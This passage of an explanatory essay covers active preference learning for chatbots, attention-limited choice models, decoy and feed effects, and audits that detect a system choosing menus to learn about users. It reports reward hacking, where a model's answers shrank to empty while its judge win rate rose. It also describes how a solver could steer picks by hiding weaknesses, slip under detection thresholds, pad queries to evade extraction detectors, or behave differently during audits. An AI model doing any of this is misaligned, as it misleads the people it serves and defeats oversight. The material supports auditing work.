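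Selection seemed to prevent some collapses, but not reliably. The researchers tested each chatbot's general abilities on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. When a small Gemma model trained with a safety-focused judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and stayed about the same with selected ones. Results varied widely across the random runs, which suggests that some collapsed and others did not. But on a dataset of general instructions, with the weakest judge, a small Llama model lost an average of 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

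### Nine ways to choose a pair

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more selection rules. For about 60,000 prompts, they collected answers from 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Nine rules each selected two answers per prompt. For most of the rules, a large Qwen model acted as judge, scoring the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions.

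The researchers then trained a chatbot on each set of pairs with DPO and tested it on four benchmarks. They also trained a separate reward model on each set and used the RewardBench 2 benchmark to test how often it recognised the better answer. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Chatbot | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
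| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random answers, and one of the other three | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from one large and one small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two answers that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
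| MaxMinLCB | A probable best answer and its toughest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | One that could be the best and one that could be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The researchers treat differences of less than 0.008 between chatbots and 0.02 between reward models as noise. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either of their own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, a chatbot did better than with 60,000 pairs from Random, UltraFeedback, InfoMax, DTS or MaxMinLCB. The paper's headline figure of one-sixth of the data comes from this result. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

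The large reduction in pairs needed was clearest with DPO. When models were trained with two other methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB still needed fewer pairs than the other rules, but random pairs did remarkably well once there were enough of them. The two rules reduce the number of judgements needed but not the computing, since 30 models still have to answer each prompt.

In five repeat runs, chatbots improved by an average of 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB, still more than twice the improvement with random pairs. Reward models improved by 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as with random pairs. The evidence that these rules help train a chatbot is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they help a reward model learn the judge's preferences, although the repeats may have used different settings.

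### Why the results differ

The studies used different baselines. The tenfold gain is relative to offline training, where the menus never improve. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, even the random pairs came from the latest version of the chatbot, much as in Asghari and colleagues' online method. Their results therefore concern only the last step, from random pairs to selected ones, and don't contradict the tenfold gain.

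The selection rules were also very different. Asghari and colleagues look for pairs on which 100 reward estimates disagree. Oh and colleagues start with prompts that get unpredictable answers, but this doesn't imply uncertainty about what people want. A request for a poem about a river can produce thousands of different poems even when there is no doubt about what kind of poem the user likes. Their rule then prioritises pairs where the chatbot already strongly favours one answer. If people pick that answer 95% of the time, each pick provides at most 0.29 bits of information. Their results are therefore evidence against this rule, and much weaker evidence against showing pairs with a high expected information gain. Oh and colleagues list the use of a single rule as a limitation.

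DRTS and DeltaUCB also favour large gaps, but they choose among answers from 30 very different models. On the judge's five-point scale, the preferred answers in DRTS's pairs averaged 4.75 and the rejected ones 1.97. With DTS, which did worse than random pairs, the averages were 4.86 and 4.58. A large gap shows the chatbot clearly what to imitate and what to avoid. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to the 15 largest models, performance dropped substantially, but a pool of the five largest and five smallest did almost as well as all 30. Oh and colleagues' chatbots could choose only from their own answers, which probably differed much less.

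Another explanation, from Oh and colleagues, is that modern chatbots learn so much from ordinary text that preference training only has to adjust their style, and random pairs are enough for that. In the terms used earlier, the solver starts with little uncertainty, so good menus can't save many picks. This may be part of the reason, but the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model had also learned from huge amounts of text, and selection still helped it. Nobody in these studies trained a chatbot with more than nine billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether selection would help a much larger one more or less.

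Even choosing queries by expected information gain can fail when preferences depend on many features. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulated a person working with a robot. To predict the person's preferences with 10% error, the system needed 958 random queries, 563 selected by expected information gain, or 413 selected by a different rule. The advantage of expected information gain shrank as the number of features grew, and with the most features it needed more queries than random selection. Preferences about text probably depend on many features too.

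### Why a higher win rate is not goal reconstruction

DeltaQwen assumes that the answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters is better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion, so its pairs contain no bits from a judge. The chatbot trained on these pairs still had the largest average gain in the table. It also had the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers the chatbot's answers to another model's. But the reward model trained on the same pairs was by far the worst of the nine.

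InfoMax had nearly the opposite result. Its chatbot tied for the smallest gain, but its reward model did at least as well as the one trained on random pairs. InfoMax mostly selected answers from small, older models, because the quality of those answers was hard to predict. The judge's choice between two mediocre answers reveals something about the judge's standards, but neither answer is a good example for a chatbot to copy.

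A solver can please people more by improving in ways that everyone likes. Suppose the bridge solver's drawings are hard to read, and it learns to draw clearly. Engineers with any of the eight goals would prefer the new drawings, so its win rate against the old version could reach 90%, but it would still have all three bits of uncertainty about what a particular engineer wants. Conversely, a solver that has only one kind of bridge to offer could work out the engineer's goal exactly without raising its win rate.

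A win rate can rise while the answers become useless. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs with the safety-focused judge, a small Gemma model's answers got steadily shorter. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, but the win rate was above 70%. An empty answer can't contain anything harmful, which may be why the judge preferred it. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, training had fitted the model to the procedure for judging answers instead of to what people want.

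Asghari and colleagues' result has a similar limitation, because the same simulated chooser both provided the picks and scored the finished chatbots. The chatbot reached its win rate with fewer than 20,000 two-way picks, each carrying at most one bit, so it needed less than 20,000 bits from the chooser. But the win rate doesn't show how much of the chooser's goal the system had learned. Better measures would be how accurately its reward model predicts new picks, or how much the predictions of its 100 networks still differ.

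RewardBench 2 comes closer to this, but it compares the reward model's choices with the benchmark's own labels, not with the judge's. The Qwen judge scored only 0.744, so a perfect copy of it would have scored the same. The best reward model in the table reached 0.629.

Win rates can also hide how strongly people feel. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which five of 13 engineers strongly prefer a striking bridge to any of several plain ones. Their utility gap is 2.2, and they pick the striking bridge 90% of the time. The other eight prefer any plain bridge by a gap of 1.1 and pick the striking one 25% of the time. None of them cares which plain bridge they get.

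The striking bridge beats each plain one in 5/13 × 90% + 8/13 × 25% = 50% of comparisons, and two plain bridges also split the picks evenly. If the solver gets one pick from each engineer and has no other information about the bridges, either option in a pair is equally likely to be picked, whichever pairs the solver shows. Yet the striking bridge is better on average, because five engineers prefer it by 2.2 each (11 in total), while the other eight prefer a plain one by 1.1 each (8.8 in total). Several picks known to come from the same engineer, collected for each engineer, would reveal the two groups.

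### From simulated choosers to people

Simulated choosers are more regular than people. The reward model in Asghari and colleagues' experiment gives the same pair the same odds every time and merges many people's tastes into one consistent set of scores. Its mistakes follow the logit choice model exactly, as the learning method assumes. Real raters may be tired or inattentive, or may change their minds. Even a system that reconstructed a simulated chooser's goal perfectly might not have learned what people want. On one benchmark, Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time.

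None of the three studies repeated its main experiment with human raters. The closest evidence is that Zhao and Jun's near-tie rule succeeded on pairs that people had already judged. They did not test it on new answers that a chatbot wrote for people to compare.

Results from other fields are mixed. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four rules for choosing which posts to label when training a hate-speech detector, and none reliably beat random sampling with either human or language-model labels. However, that task involves classifying posts rather than comparing options.

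Brodkey and colleagues used real ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, but simulated one pick per person from the ratings. Their system learned which coffees to serve to overlapping groups, such as people of a certain age or coffee experts. The adaptive version paired a random coffee with another that it was currently likely to serve. For each group, they divided the best average rating it could get from one fixed mix of coffees by the average rating it got, then looked at the worst-served group. This ratio averaged 1.091 with random pairs and 1.080 with adaptive ones, where 1 would match the best fixed mix. In a similar test with ratings generated by a language model, adaptive pairs lowered the ratio from 1.099 to 1.070.

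The most encouraging result with people comes from robotics. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people teaching a robot can't attend to everything at once, so their teaching conveys some features of a task better than others. In their method, the robot asks for comparisons that target the features it is still unsure about, and explains to the person what to look at. In simulations with few questions, this targeting did up to 30.8% better than a standard adaptive method. In a study with human users, targeting and explanations each made the robot's estimate of the person's goal significantly more accurate, and they worked best together.

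## Why choices may not show what people want

The explanations in that robot study may have helped because people can't weigh a difference they haven't noticed. Most methods so far assume that the gap in value between two options determines how often people pick the better one. If people overlook some differences, or choose out of habits that don't reflect what they want, a solver can predict their choices well and still infer the wrong goals.

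Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes a choice between two designs, A and B, with one formula:

log odds of picking A = default + attention × difference in value

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: 0 for a 50-50 split, about 0.4 for 60-40 and about 2 for 88-12. The difference in value is how much better A would seem to the engineer after they had considered everything relevant. When attention is 1 and there is no default, the formula is the ordinary logit choice model. When attention is 0, value has no effect on the pick. The default covers anything that favours A regardless of its value, such as its place at the top of the page. Xing takes the idea from economic models in which people limit the effort they put into comparing options, but treats the formula itself as an assumption.

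### Close or hidden

An engineer might compare two bridge designs that are alike except that one has poor drainage, which will rust its deck within 20 years. If the difference in value is 2 and the engineer studies both designs fully, they will pick the better bridge 88% of the time. If the drainage plan is on page 40 and attention to it falls to 0.2, they will pick the better bridge 60% of the time. If they never read that far, they will pick each bridge half the time, as they would if the two were equally good. From that even split, a solver that assumes the logit choice model would infer that the engineer doesn't care about rust.

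Low attention also makes learning much slower. Xing proves that finding out which of two options is better takes at least on the order of

1 / (attention² × difference²)

picks. With an attention of 0.2 instead of 1, that is 1/0.2² = 25 times as many. For example, if the difference in value is 1 and attention is full, the better design gets 73% of the picks, and the majority of 11 picks is right about 95% of the time. With an attention of 0.2, it gets 55%, and the same reliability takes about 270 picks. In terms of channel capacity, each pick carries 0.007 bits instead of 0.16.

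Those 270 picks would at least give the right answer eventually, because the example has no default option. The table shows four explanations for a 60% share, each with log odds of 0.4.

| What is going on | Default | Attention | A's advantage in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is slightly better, and the engineer notices | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
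| They are equally good, but A is listed first | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| B is much better, but this is hard to see and A is listed first | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2 |

A passive log can't separate these cases, however long it is. Xing proves that any set of choice shares is consistent with any values for the options, given the right defaults. Even if an analyst knows that there are no defaults, any values that agree with the majority in every pair will fit, so the analyst still can't tell how large the differences in value are. A more powerful statistical model can't help, because the data are the same under every explanation. But the proof lets attention and defaults vary freely from pair to pair. An analyst with good reason to think that there were no defaults and that attention was the same for every pair could recover the values up to a common scale.

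According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), when many people choose anonymously between two options, their picks can't show whether a split comes from lasting differences between people or from people who had no clear preference and had to pick something. To tell these apart, a solver would need richer data, such as repeated picks by the same engineer or responses from a "can't decide" button.

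### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Varying attention can produce a wrong ranking even if there are no defaults and most people pick the better option every time. Xing gives an example with three options whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. The table applies it to three bridges, and the solver shows each pair equally often.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Picks for the better design | Picks predicted by the fitted logit model |
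| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

A is the best design and wins both of its comparisons, but the fitted model gives B the highest utility (1.11, compared with 0.98 for A and 0 for C). When every pair appears equally often, the logit model ranks designs by their total share of picks, which is 120% for A (60% + 60%) and 128% for B (40% + 88%). B's total is higher because C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A.

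The result also depends on the menus. If the solver showed A and B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the same method would rank A first. Two solvers could therefore collect unlimited picks from the same engineer and reach different conclusions about which bridge the engineer likes best.

A solver can detect that something is wrong by adding the log odds around a loop of comparisons. If each design had a single utility, the sum would be zero. In this example, going from A to B, B to C and C back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. The solver can't tell from this sum which of the three comparisons got too much or too little attention.

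### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing looked for such loops in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two language models. The dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would cause on average. If each model had a single score, a share this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

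The loops are real but small, since the best set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits per vote and part of that loss is noise. Attention may not cause them, because the data combine different people and prompts, and mixing groups with different tastes can also create loops. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence for loops fell just short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

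A lack of loops wouldn't prove that the scores reflect what people want. If voters habitually favour familiar formats, a model that uses one gains a similar advantage in every comparison. In the logit analysis, that advantage raises the model's score without creating a loop.

The second study used existing data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. A given difference affected the choices of the most sensitive person six times as strongly as those of the least sensitive. Xing's formula treats this variation as a difference in attention, although some people may just have had better eyesight.

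On average, each pick gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time gave 0.035 bits about how much closer. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This fits Sawarni and colleagues' finding that response times show how strong a preference is.

Xing suggests recording response times to help distinguish close comparisons from hidden ones. This seems likely to work for people who notice a difference but struggle to judge it. But if an engineer never opens page 40, what is on it doesn't affect their response time. The experiment doesn't test this case because both bars were in plain view.

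Xing also found that, for the same difference in angle, the odds of people picking a bar were about 2.5 times as high when they spent an extra second looking at it rather than at the other bar. This might be the kind of default in the formula, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to pick it.

### What varying the menus can fix

A solver can measure some defaults by swapping the order of the designs. Suppose the engineer picks A 70% of the time when it is listed first and 50% of the time when it is listed second. The log odds of picking A are then 0.85 and 0. Listing A first raises its log odds by the same amount that listing it second lowers them, so the average, 0.42, is A's advantage without the effect of order. That average corresponds to picking A 60% of the time, while a passive log where A always came first would have given 70%.

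Swapping the designs' positions only reveals habits that depend on position. Someone who habitually picks arches, or designs with glossy drawings, will still do so wherever those designs appear on the page. The solver could test for the effect of glossy drawings by redrawing the same bridge in a plainer style. But showing more menus wouldn't help it tell a habit of picking arches from a genuine taste for them.

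Xing concludes that choosing better pairs can't make up for low attention if it doesn't change how much attention people pay. Xing's limits on learning depend on how much information each pick carries, so they still apply when a solver uses earlier picks to select each new pair. In the example with 0.007 bits per pick, the solver would need at least about 420 picks to work out which of eight goals the engineer has, compared with 19 at full attention.

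Low attention can also lead a solver to misjudge which pairs are worth showing. Some rules favor pairs whose picks split evenly, on the assumption that the person finds the two options about equally good. If the engineer hasn't noticed the drainage problem, the picks between the two bridges split evenly. The solver then collects more picks to settle which bridge is better, and assigns a higher and higher probability to the two being equally good.

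The exception is when changing the menu also changes what people notice. The solver could offer two bridges that are identical except for drainage, with the drainage plans on the first page. Attention might then rise from 0.2 to nearly 1, and the solver would learn as much from 11 picks as it otherwise would from 270. This also gives the solver considerable influence over what people pick. If it puts A's strengths on the first page and leaves its weaknesses on page 40, the engineer's picks will favour A, and the picks alone won't show why.

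### Decoys

The other designs on the menu can affect a choice too. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Most choice models, including the logit model, imply that this can't happen.

In one experiment, 153 business students chose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets. One choice was between a $1.80 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 50 and a $2.60 six-pack with a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a $1.80 six-pack with a rating of 40. The decoy is clearly worse than the first beer (the target), which has the same price and a higher rating, but not clearly worse than the second (the competitor), which costs more.

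Students picked decoys only about 2% of the time, but adding one raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points in comparisons between groups of students. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share fell only from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier choices.

Later attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, report that it typically disappears when people taste a drink or see a photo of a hotel room instead of reading a number for its quality. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, ran a much larger test, using a plan the journal had accepted in advance. They recruited 2,293 people and varied how they presented six products, using numbers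 or bar charts, two layouts and all six orders of the three options. The decoy effect was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations. On average, people picked the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor; with no effect, they would have picked both equally often. The effect was strongest when the decoy came first and the target second, and weaker with charts than with numbers.

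The effect seems to be much smaller in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They looked at pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better rated, and compared shops where the other wines on sale made one or the other look good. The preference between the two shifted by only about 1%. However, they had to infer which wines were on offer from what a shop sold that day, which may have blurred the effect. Choosing between bridge designs from a table of costs and lifespans is also more like the laboratory experiments than like shopping for wine.

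A solver can detect decoy effects by showing the same two designs with and without a third. If the engineer picks A over B 50% of the time when they are shown alone and 60% of the time when a poor copy of A is also shown, the solver has found a decoy effect. A passive log where the poor copy was always present wouldn't reveal it. Even with both figures, it's unclear which is closer to what the engineer wants. Showing the pair alone seems the more natural test, but the 60% figure could be closer because seeing a third design might help the engineer judge whether A's price is reasonable.

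### When menus change the chooser

What people see can change what they like, so the engineer's goal may not be fixed, as we have assumed so far. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments that tested this. In two of them, people watched a television programme and rated it right after. A rating from a recommender system pulled their own ratings towards it. The pull grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the system's rating, and it was weaker when people had reason to think the system was unreliable. A system that learned from these ratings would partly be learning from its own predictions.

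In a larger experiment, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other was X's algorithmic feed, which selects and reorders posts and adds some from other accounts.

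Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's political views in a conservative direction. The share of their top policy priorities that matched Republicans' rose from 38% to 43%, and the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 20% to 25%. Support for either party didn't change detectably. The share who followed at least one conservative account rose from 8% to 12%.

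Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm led them to. A solver may therefore be unable to undo the effects of its menus by going back to the old ones. Those effects are probably smaller, though, because a feed of political posts influences people much more than an occasional menu of bridges.

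Some apparent changes in taste may be people discovering what they already liked. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns about their own tastes from what a provider offers. The consumer learns their tastes if the offers vary enough, but if two features always appear together, more experience teaches them little. For example, an engineer whose striking bridges have all gone over budget may believe they dislike striking bridges. One cheap striking bridge could change the engineer's choices without changing their underlying tastes.

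Gauthier and colleagues could measure the feed's effect because they had a randomly chosen comparison group. A platform with millions of users can do the same by withholding its experimental menus from some of them. A solver working with one engineer can only show an early pair of options again and check whether the engineer chooses differently. If so, the cause could be the solver's menus, a new budget, or news of a bridge collapse.

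## How to detect that menus are being used to learn about people

An engineer, or the engineer's employer, may want to know whether a solver is choosing its menus in order to learn about the engineer. Nearly every pick reveals something, so a test must check whether the menus revealed more about the engineer than the task required. Nobody seems to have published such a test on an AI solver. The nearest evidence comes from audits of advertising and social media, and from attempts to catch people who query AI models in order to copy them.

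### Signs in the menus

An auditor who sees only the menus and picks could start with four signs, though each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plausible goals disagree about the pick and split it evenly | A bridge that is cheap to build against one that is cheap to maintain | Both are good designs that suit different engineers |
| The options differ in one feature at a time | Two bridges that are identical except for their piers | The solver made a small change to a good design |
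| The menu includes clearly inferior options | Spans of 45 and 75 metres when the solver's best estimate is 60 | The solver overrates designs it has little data on |
| Menus depend on past picks when the task doesn't | An engineer who only wants the strongest bridge gets different menus after picking a striking one | The solver reuses parts of designs that people accepted |

Recommender systems can overrate unfamiliar options. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Chinese shopping platform Taobao simply gave unfamiliar content more exposure, its ranking models systematically overestimated this content, and users' discovery of new interests didn't improve significantly. A system that puts a poor design on a menu may likewise have overrated it by mistake.

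### Comparing the menus with the declared rule

To judge whether the signs appear too often, the auditor has to know how often they would appear anyway. This requires a declared rule, meaning a statement of how the solver is supposed to choose which candidates to show. The test then has four steps:

1. Write down the declared rule precisely enough for a program to follow it.
2. For each real menu, use the rule to simulate many alternatives from the candidates that were available at the time. If the rule uses past picks, give the program the same ones.
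3. Calculate the expected information gain of every menu, real and simulated, under a reference model of choosers. This is a list of plausible goals with their probabilities and an error rate.
4. Check whether the real menus are more informative than the simulated ones.

Suppose the declared rule produces evenly split menus 20% of the time. Fifty menus should then include about 10 evenly split ones, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2.8. If the log contains 22, that is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, and the chance of getting at least that many by following the rule is about one in 10,000.

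The result would be very different if the declared rule were to show the two best candidates. The top two designs out of many tend to be close in quality, so this rule might produce evenly split menus 40% of the time. The auditor should then expect 20 evenly split menus, so finding 22 would not be suspicious. But if the auditor compared the log with random pairs of candidates, of which perhaps 5% are evenly split, they would expect only 2.5 and wrongly accuse the solver.

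Counting evenly split menus is a crude test because some tasks allow more of them than others. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method for checking which model an online AI service is running, which suggests a better comparison. The auditor gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. For menus, the auditor could simulate 99 alternatives to each real one and rank all 100 from lowest to highest expected information gain. If the system isn't choosing menus to learn about people, the average rank of 50 real menus should be about 50, give or take 4, so an average of 63 would be suspicious.

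*Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests more generally for any difference between a service's answers and those of a trusted model. Such a test would also flag harmless departures from a solver's rule, such as showing too many steel bridges.

The comparison can miss a solver that learns quickly. If its first six menus are evenly split and the other 44 follow the rule, the log will contain about 15 evenly split menus, less than two standard deviations above the expected 10. But if every menu followed the rule, the first six would all be evenly split in only about one log in 15,600. The auditor should therefore decide in advance to test the early menus separately.

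An auditor can also miss what the solver is learning because of gaps in the reference model. If its list of goals covers only cost, piers and appearance, a series of menus that tests which charts reassure the engineer will look uninformative. And if the solver writes the candidates as well as selecting them, it can favour informative designs when writing them and then follow the declared rule exactly when selecting.

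### A dispute over a declared rule

The operators of the voting site Chatbot Arena decide which models appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) estimated how often each company's models took part in the site's daily comparisons in early 2025. The highest daily rate for any one model was 34% for Google and OpenAI, and 3.3% for the startup Reka. The paper considered rates like these inconsistent with the site's stated policy. In a passage Willison quotes, it says a policy from December 2024 had committed to a consistent rate across models.

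LMArena disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that it shows the best models more often to improve the user experience and that its policy explains this. This is much like the rule of showing the two best candidates. A later version of the policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, describes a public model's chance of appearing as "typically uniform", with adjustments for such things as new or leading models. It doesn't give the size of the adjustments, so an auditor would have to guess it to simulate the rule.

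### Evidence from attempts to copy AI models

Companies that sell access to AI models have a similar detection problem. In model extraction, someone sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) points out that this closely resembles active learning, where a learner selects the examples that will teach it the most. The person copying the model corresponds to the solver, and the model to the engineer.

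*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to detect someone copying a model by comparing a client's queries with one another. The detector measures the distance from each new query to the most similar earlier one that got the same answer. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Someone copying a model often creates queries by changing earlier ones by a set amount, so the distances bunch together.

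On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA detected two kinds of attack after 120 to 140 queries, soon after the attackers switched from natural to artificial images. It detected a slower attack after 5,560 queries, and it raised no false alarms. But on a model that recognises traffic signs, a threshold strict enough to detect every attack also raised many false alarms when an ordinary user sent successive photos of the same sign from an approaching car. A solver that refines one bridge in small steps could cause the same kind of false alarm. Attackers could escape detection by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries, and *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to several later attacks.

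A newer method is closer to the test with a declared rule. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 queries with ordinary traffic. They set the alarm threshold by comparing ordinary traffic with itself, so they don't need examples of attacks. Their method flagged every batch made up entirely of attack queries and 0.3% of ordinary batches, while an adapted version of PRADA flagged 78% of the attack batches and 7% of the ordinary ones. The new method also flagged 59% of batches in which only 5% of the queries came from an attacker.

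In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) applied the same method to weekly traffic from real chatbot users, but it raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks instead of the intended 1%. Ordinary users often act alike, for example when hundreds of students have the same homework. Khilar warns against estimating normal traffic by shuffling accounts or queries, because this breaks up such groups and makes real traffic look suspicious. Comparing a solver's menus with random pairs is a similar mistake.

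Khilar's detector couldn't distinguish copying a model from testing it. Groups of accounts that ran a standard set of maths questions triggered the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. Similarly, a solver may vary one feature at a time because the engineer asked how each feature affects the cost.

Khilar also applies a standard result on how long detection takes. If p is the share of evenly split menus under the declared rule, q is the real share and α is the acceptable rate of false alarms, the best test needs on average about

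ln(1/α) / D menus, where D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With a false alarm rate of 1% and p = 20%, detecting a solver that raises the share to 44% takes about 31 menus. Detecting one that raises it only to 25% takes about 620. Small differences can therefore still be detected with enough menus. One engineer may never see 620 menus, but a platform could combine menus from many engineers.

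By the same formula, a solver could include about nine extra evenly split menus in a log of 50 before the auditor could expect to notice. The declared rule already produces ten, which may be enough to identify one goal out of eight if they cover all three of the engineer's preferences. So a solver that passes the test may still have learned a great deal.

To estimate how much the solver could have learned about the engineer, an auditor could fit a model of the engineer to the logged menus and picks, then check how well it predicts new picks. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar method for model extraction. A monitor trains its own copy of the model on each user's queries and the answers they received, then calculates what percentage of the original's information the copy has gained. The auditor's test would measure what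 the solver could have learned, whether or not it chose the menus for that purpose.

### Changing the record of past choices

An auditor who can run the solver can use a stronger test by shuffling the record of past choices, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the menus change. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) give the theory behind this test in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, where they prove that information flows from an input to an output if and only if changing that input can change the output while the other inputs stay fixed.

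In one study of online advertising, researchers visited websites twice with one profile and once with another, to see whether the ads differed more between the profiles than between two visits with the same profile. A profile designed to look like it belonged to a gay man received many more ads for nursing schools, a difference that a reader could not have told from the ads themselves. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) introduces AdFisher, a tool that automates such experiments. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test for social media feeds in which an auditor runs the platform's algorithm on pairs of inputs, which can be the histories of invented users. The auditor needs to see only the resulting feeds, not the algorithm's code.

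For the bridge solver, the auditor could run ten fresh copies with the same brief. Five get the engineer's real record, which shows a clear preference for low building cost. The other five get a record with the same answers attached to the wrong menus, so the preference disappears. The auditor predicts that the real record will lead to pairs with more similar building costs. If past choices had no effect, the chance that the five most similar pairs would all come from runs with the real record is 1 in 252, since there are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten.

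A positive result shows that the solver uses the record, but the solver may be using it to please the engineer. A solver that caters to the engineer would show two cheap bridges, but one that is trying to learn might also show two bridges with similar costs, because it has settled the question of cost and moved on to piers. To distinguish the two kinds of solver, the auditor can calculate each menu's expected information gain given the record that the solver received. A solver that is trying to learn should keep choosing menus that test whatever that record leaves uncertain, so it should go back to testing cost when given the shuffled record.

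A fixed design passes the shuffling test, however informative its menus are. Only the comparison with the declared rule could reveal it.

The test also misses anything the solver has learned through training. For a model like Cursor's, which is trained on users' responses, removing the record of past choices from the input wouldn't remove the effect of those choices. The auditor would have to train a second copy on shuffled choices.

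A system might also behave differently during an audit. Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, note that a platform could follow the rules only while someone is testing it, and propose monitoring its feeds over time instead. A solver might recognise a shuffled record because its answers contradict one another, while another engineer's real record would be harder to spot. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no outside test can be completely reliable, so the auditor must rely on statistical evidence.

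### Function and intent

Even a clear result from both tests shows only that the menus work as questions, not that the solver or anyone who built it intended them to.

Developers often build exploration into a system openly. *PIE* (2023) describes how Facebook's video service deliberately recommends videos outside users' known interests. Without these recommendations, its training data would consist mostly of reactions to what it already recommends.

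Training can also reward a system for learning about people. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model extra reward whenever its beliefs about a user improved. In conversations with simulated students and people seeking exercise advice, it drew out more about their preferences than a model without this reward. The extra reward depends only on the change in a score for the model's beliefs, and they cite a theorem that a reward of this form doesn't change which behaviour is best overall. It only makes that behaviour easier to find in training. So a solver rewarded only for satisfying people could end up asking the same questions.

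Options chosen to learn about people are harder to distinguish from ordinary variety, as an audit of TikTok illustrates. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined the first thousand videos the app showed each of 220 users. They labelled a video "exploit" if it was linked to the user's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with a recently liked video, and "explore" if it wasn't. Slightly more than half of the videos were labelled "exploit", compared with 31% for automated accounts that behaved randomly and 20% when the researchers shuffled videos between users. They concluded that TikTok used people's known interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations.

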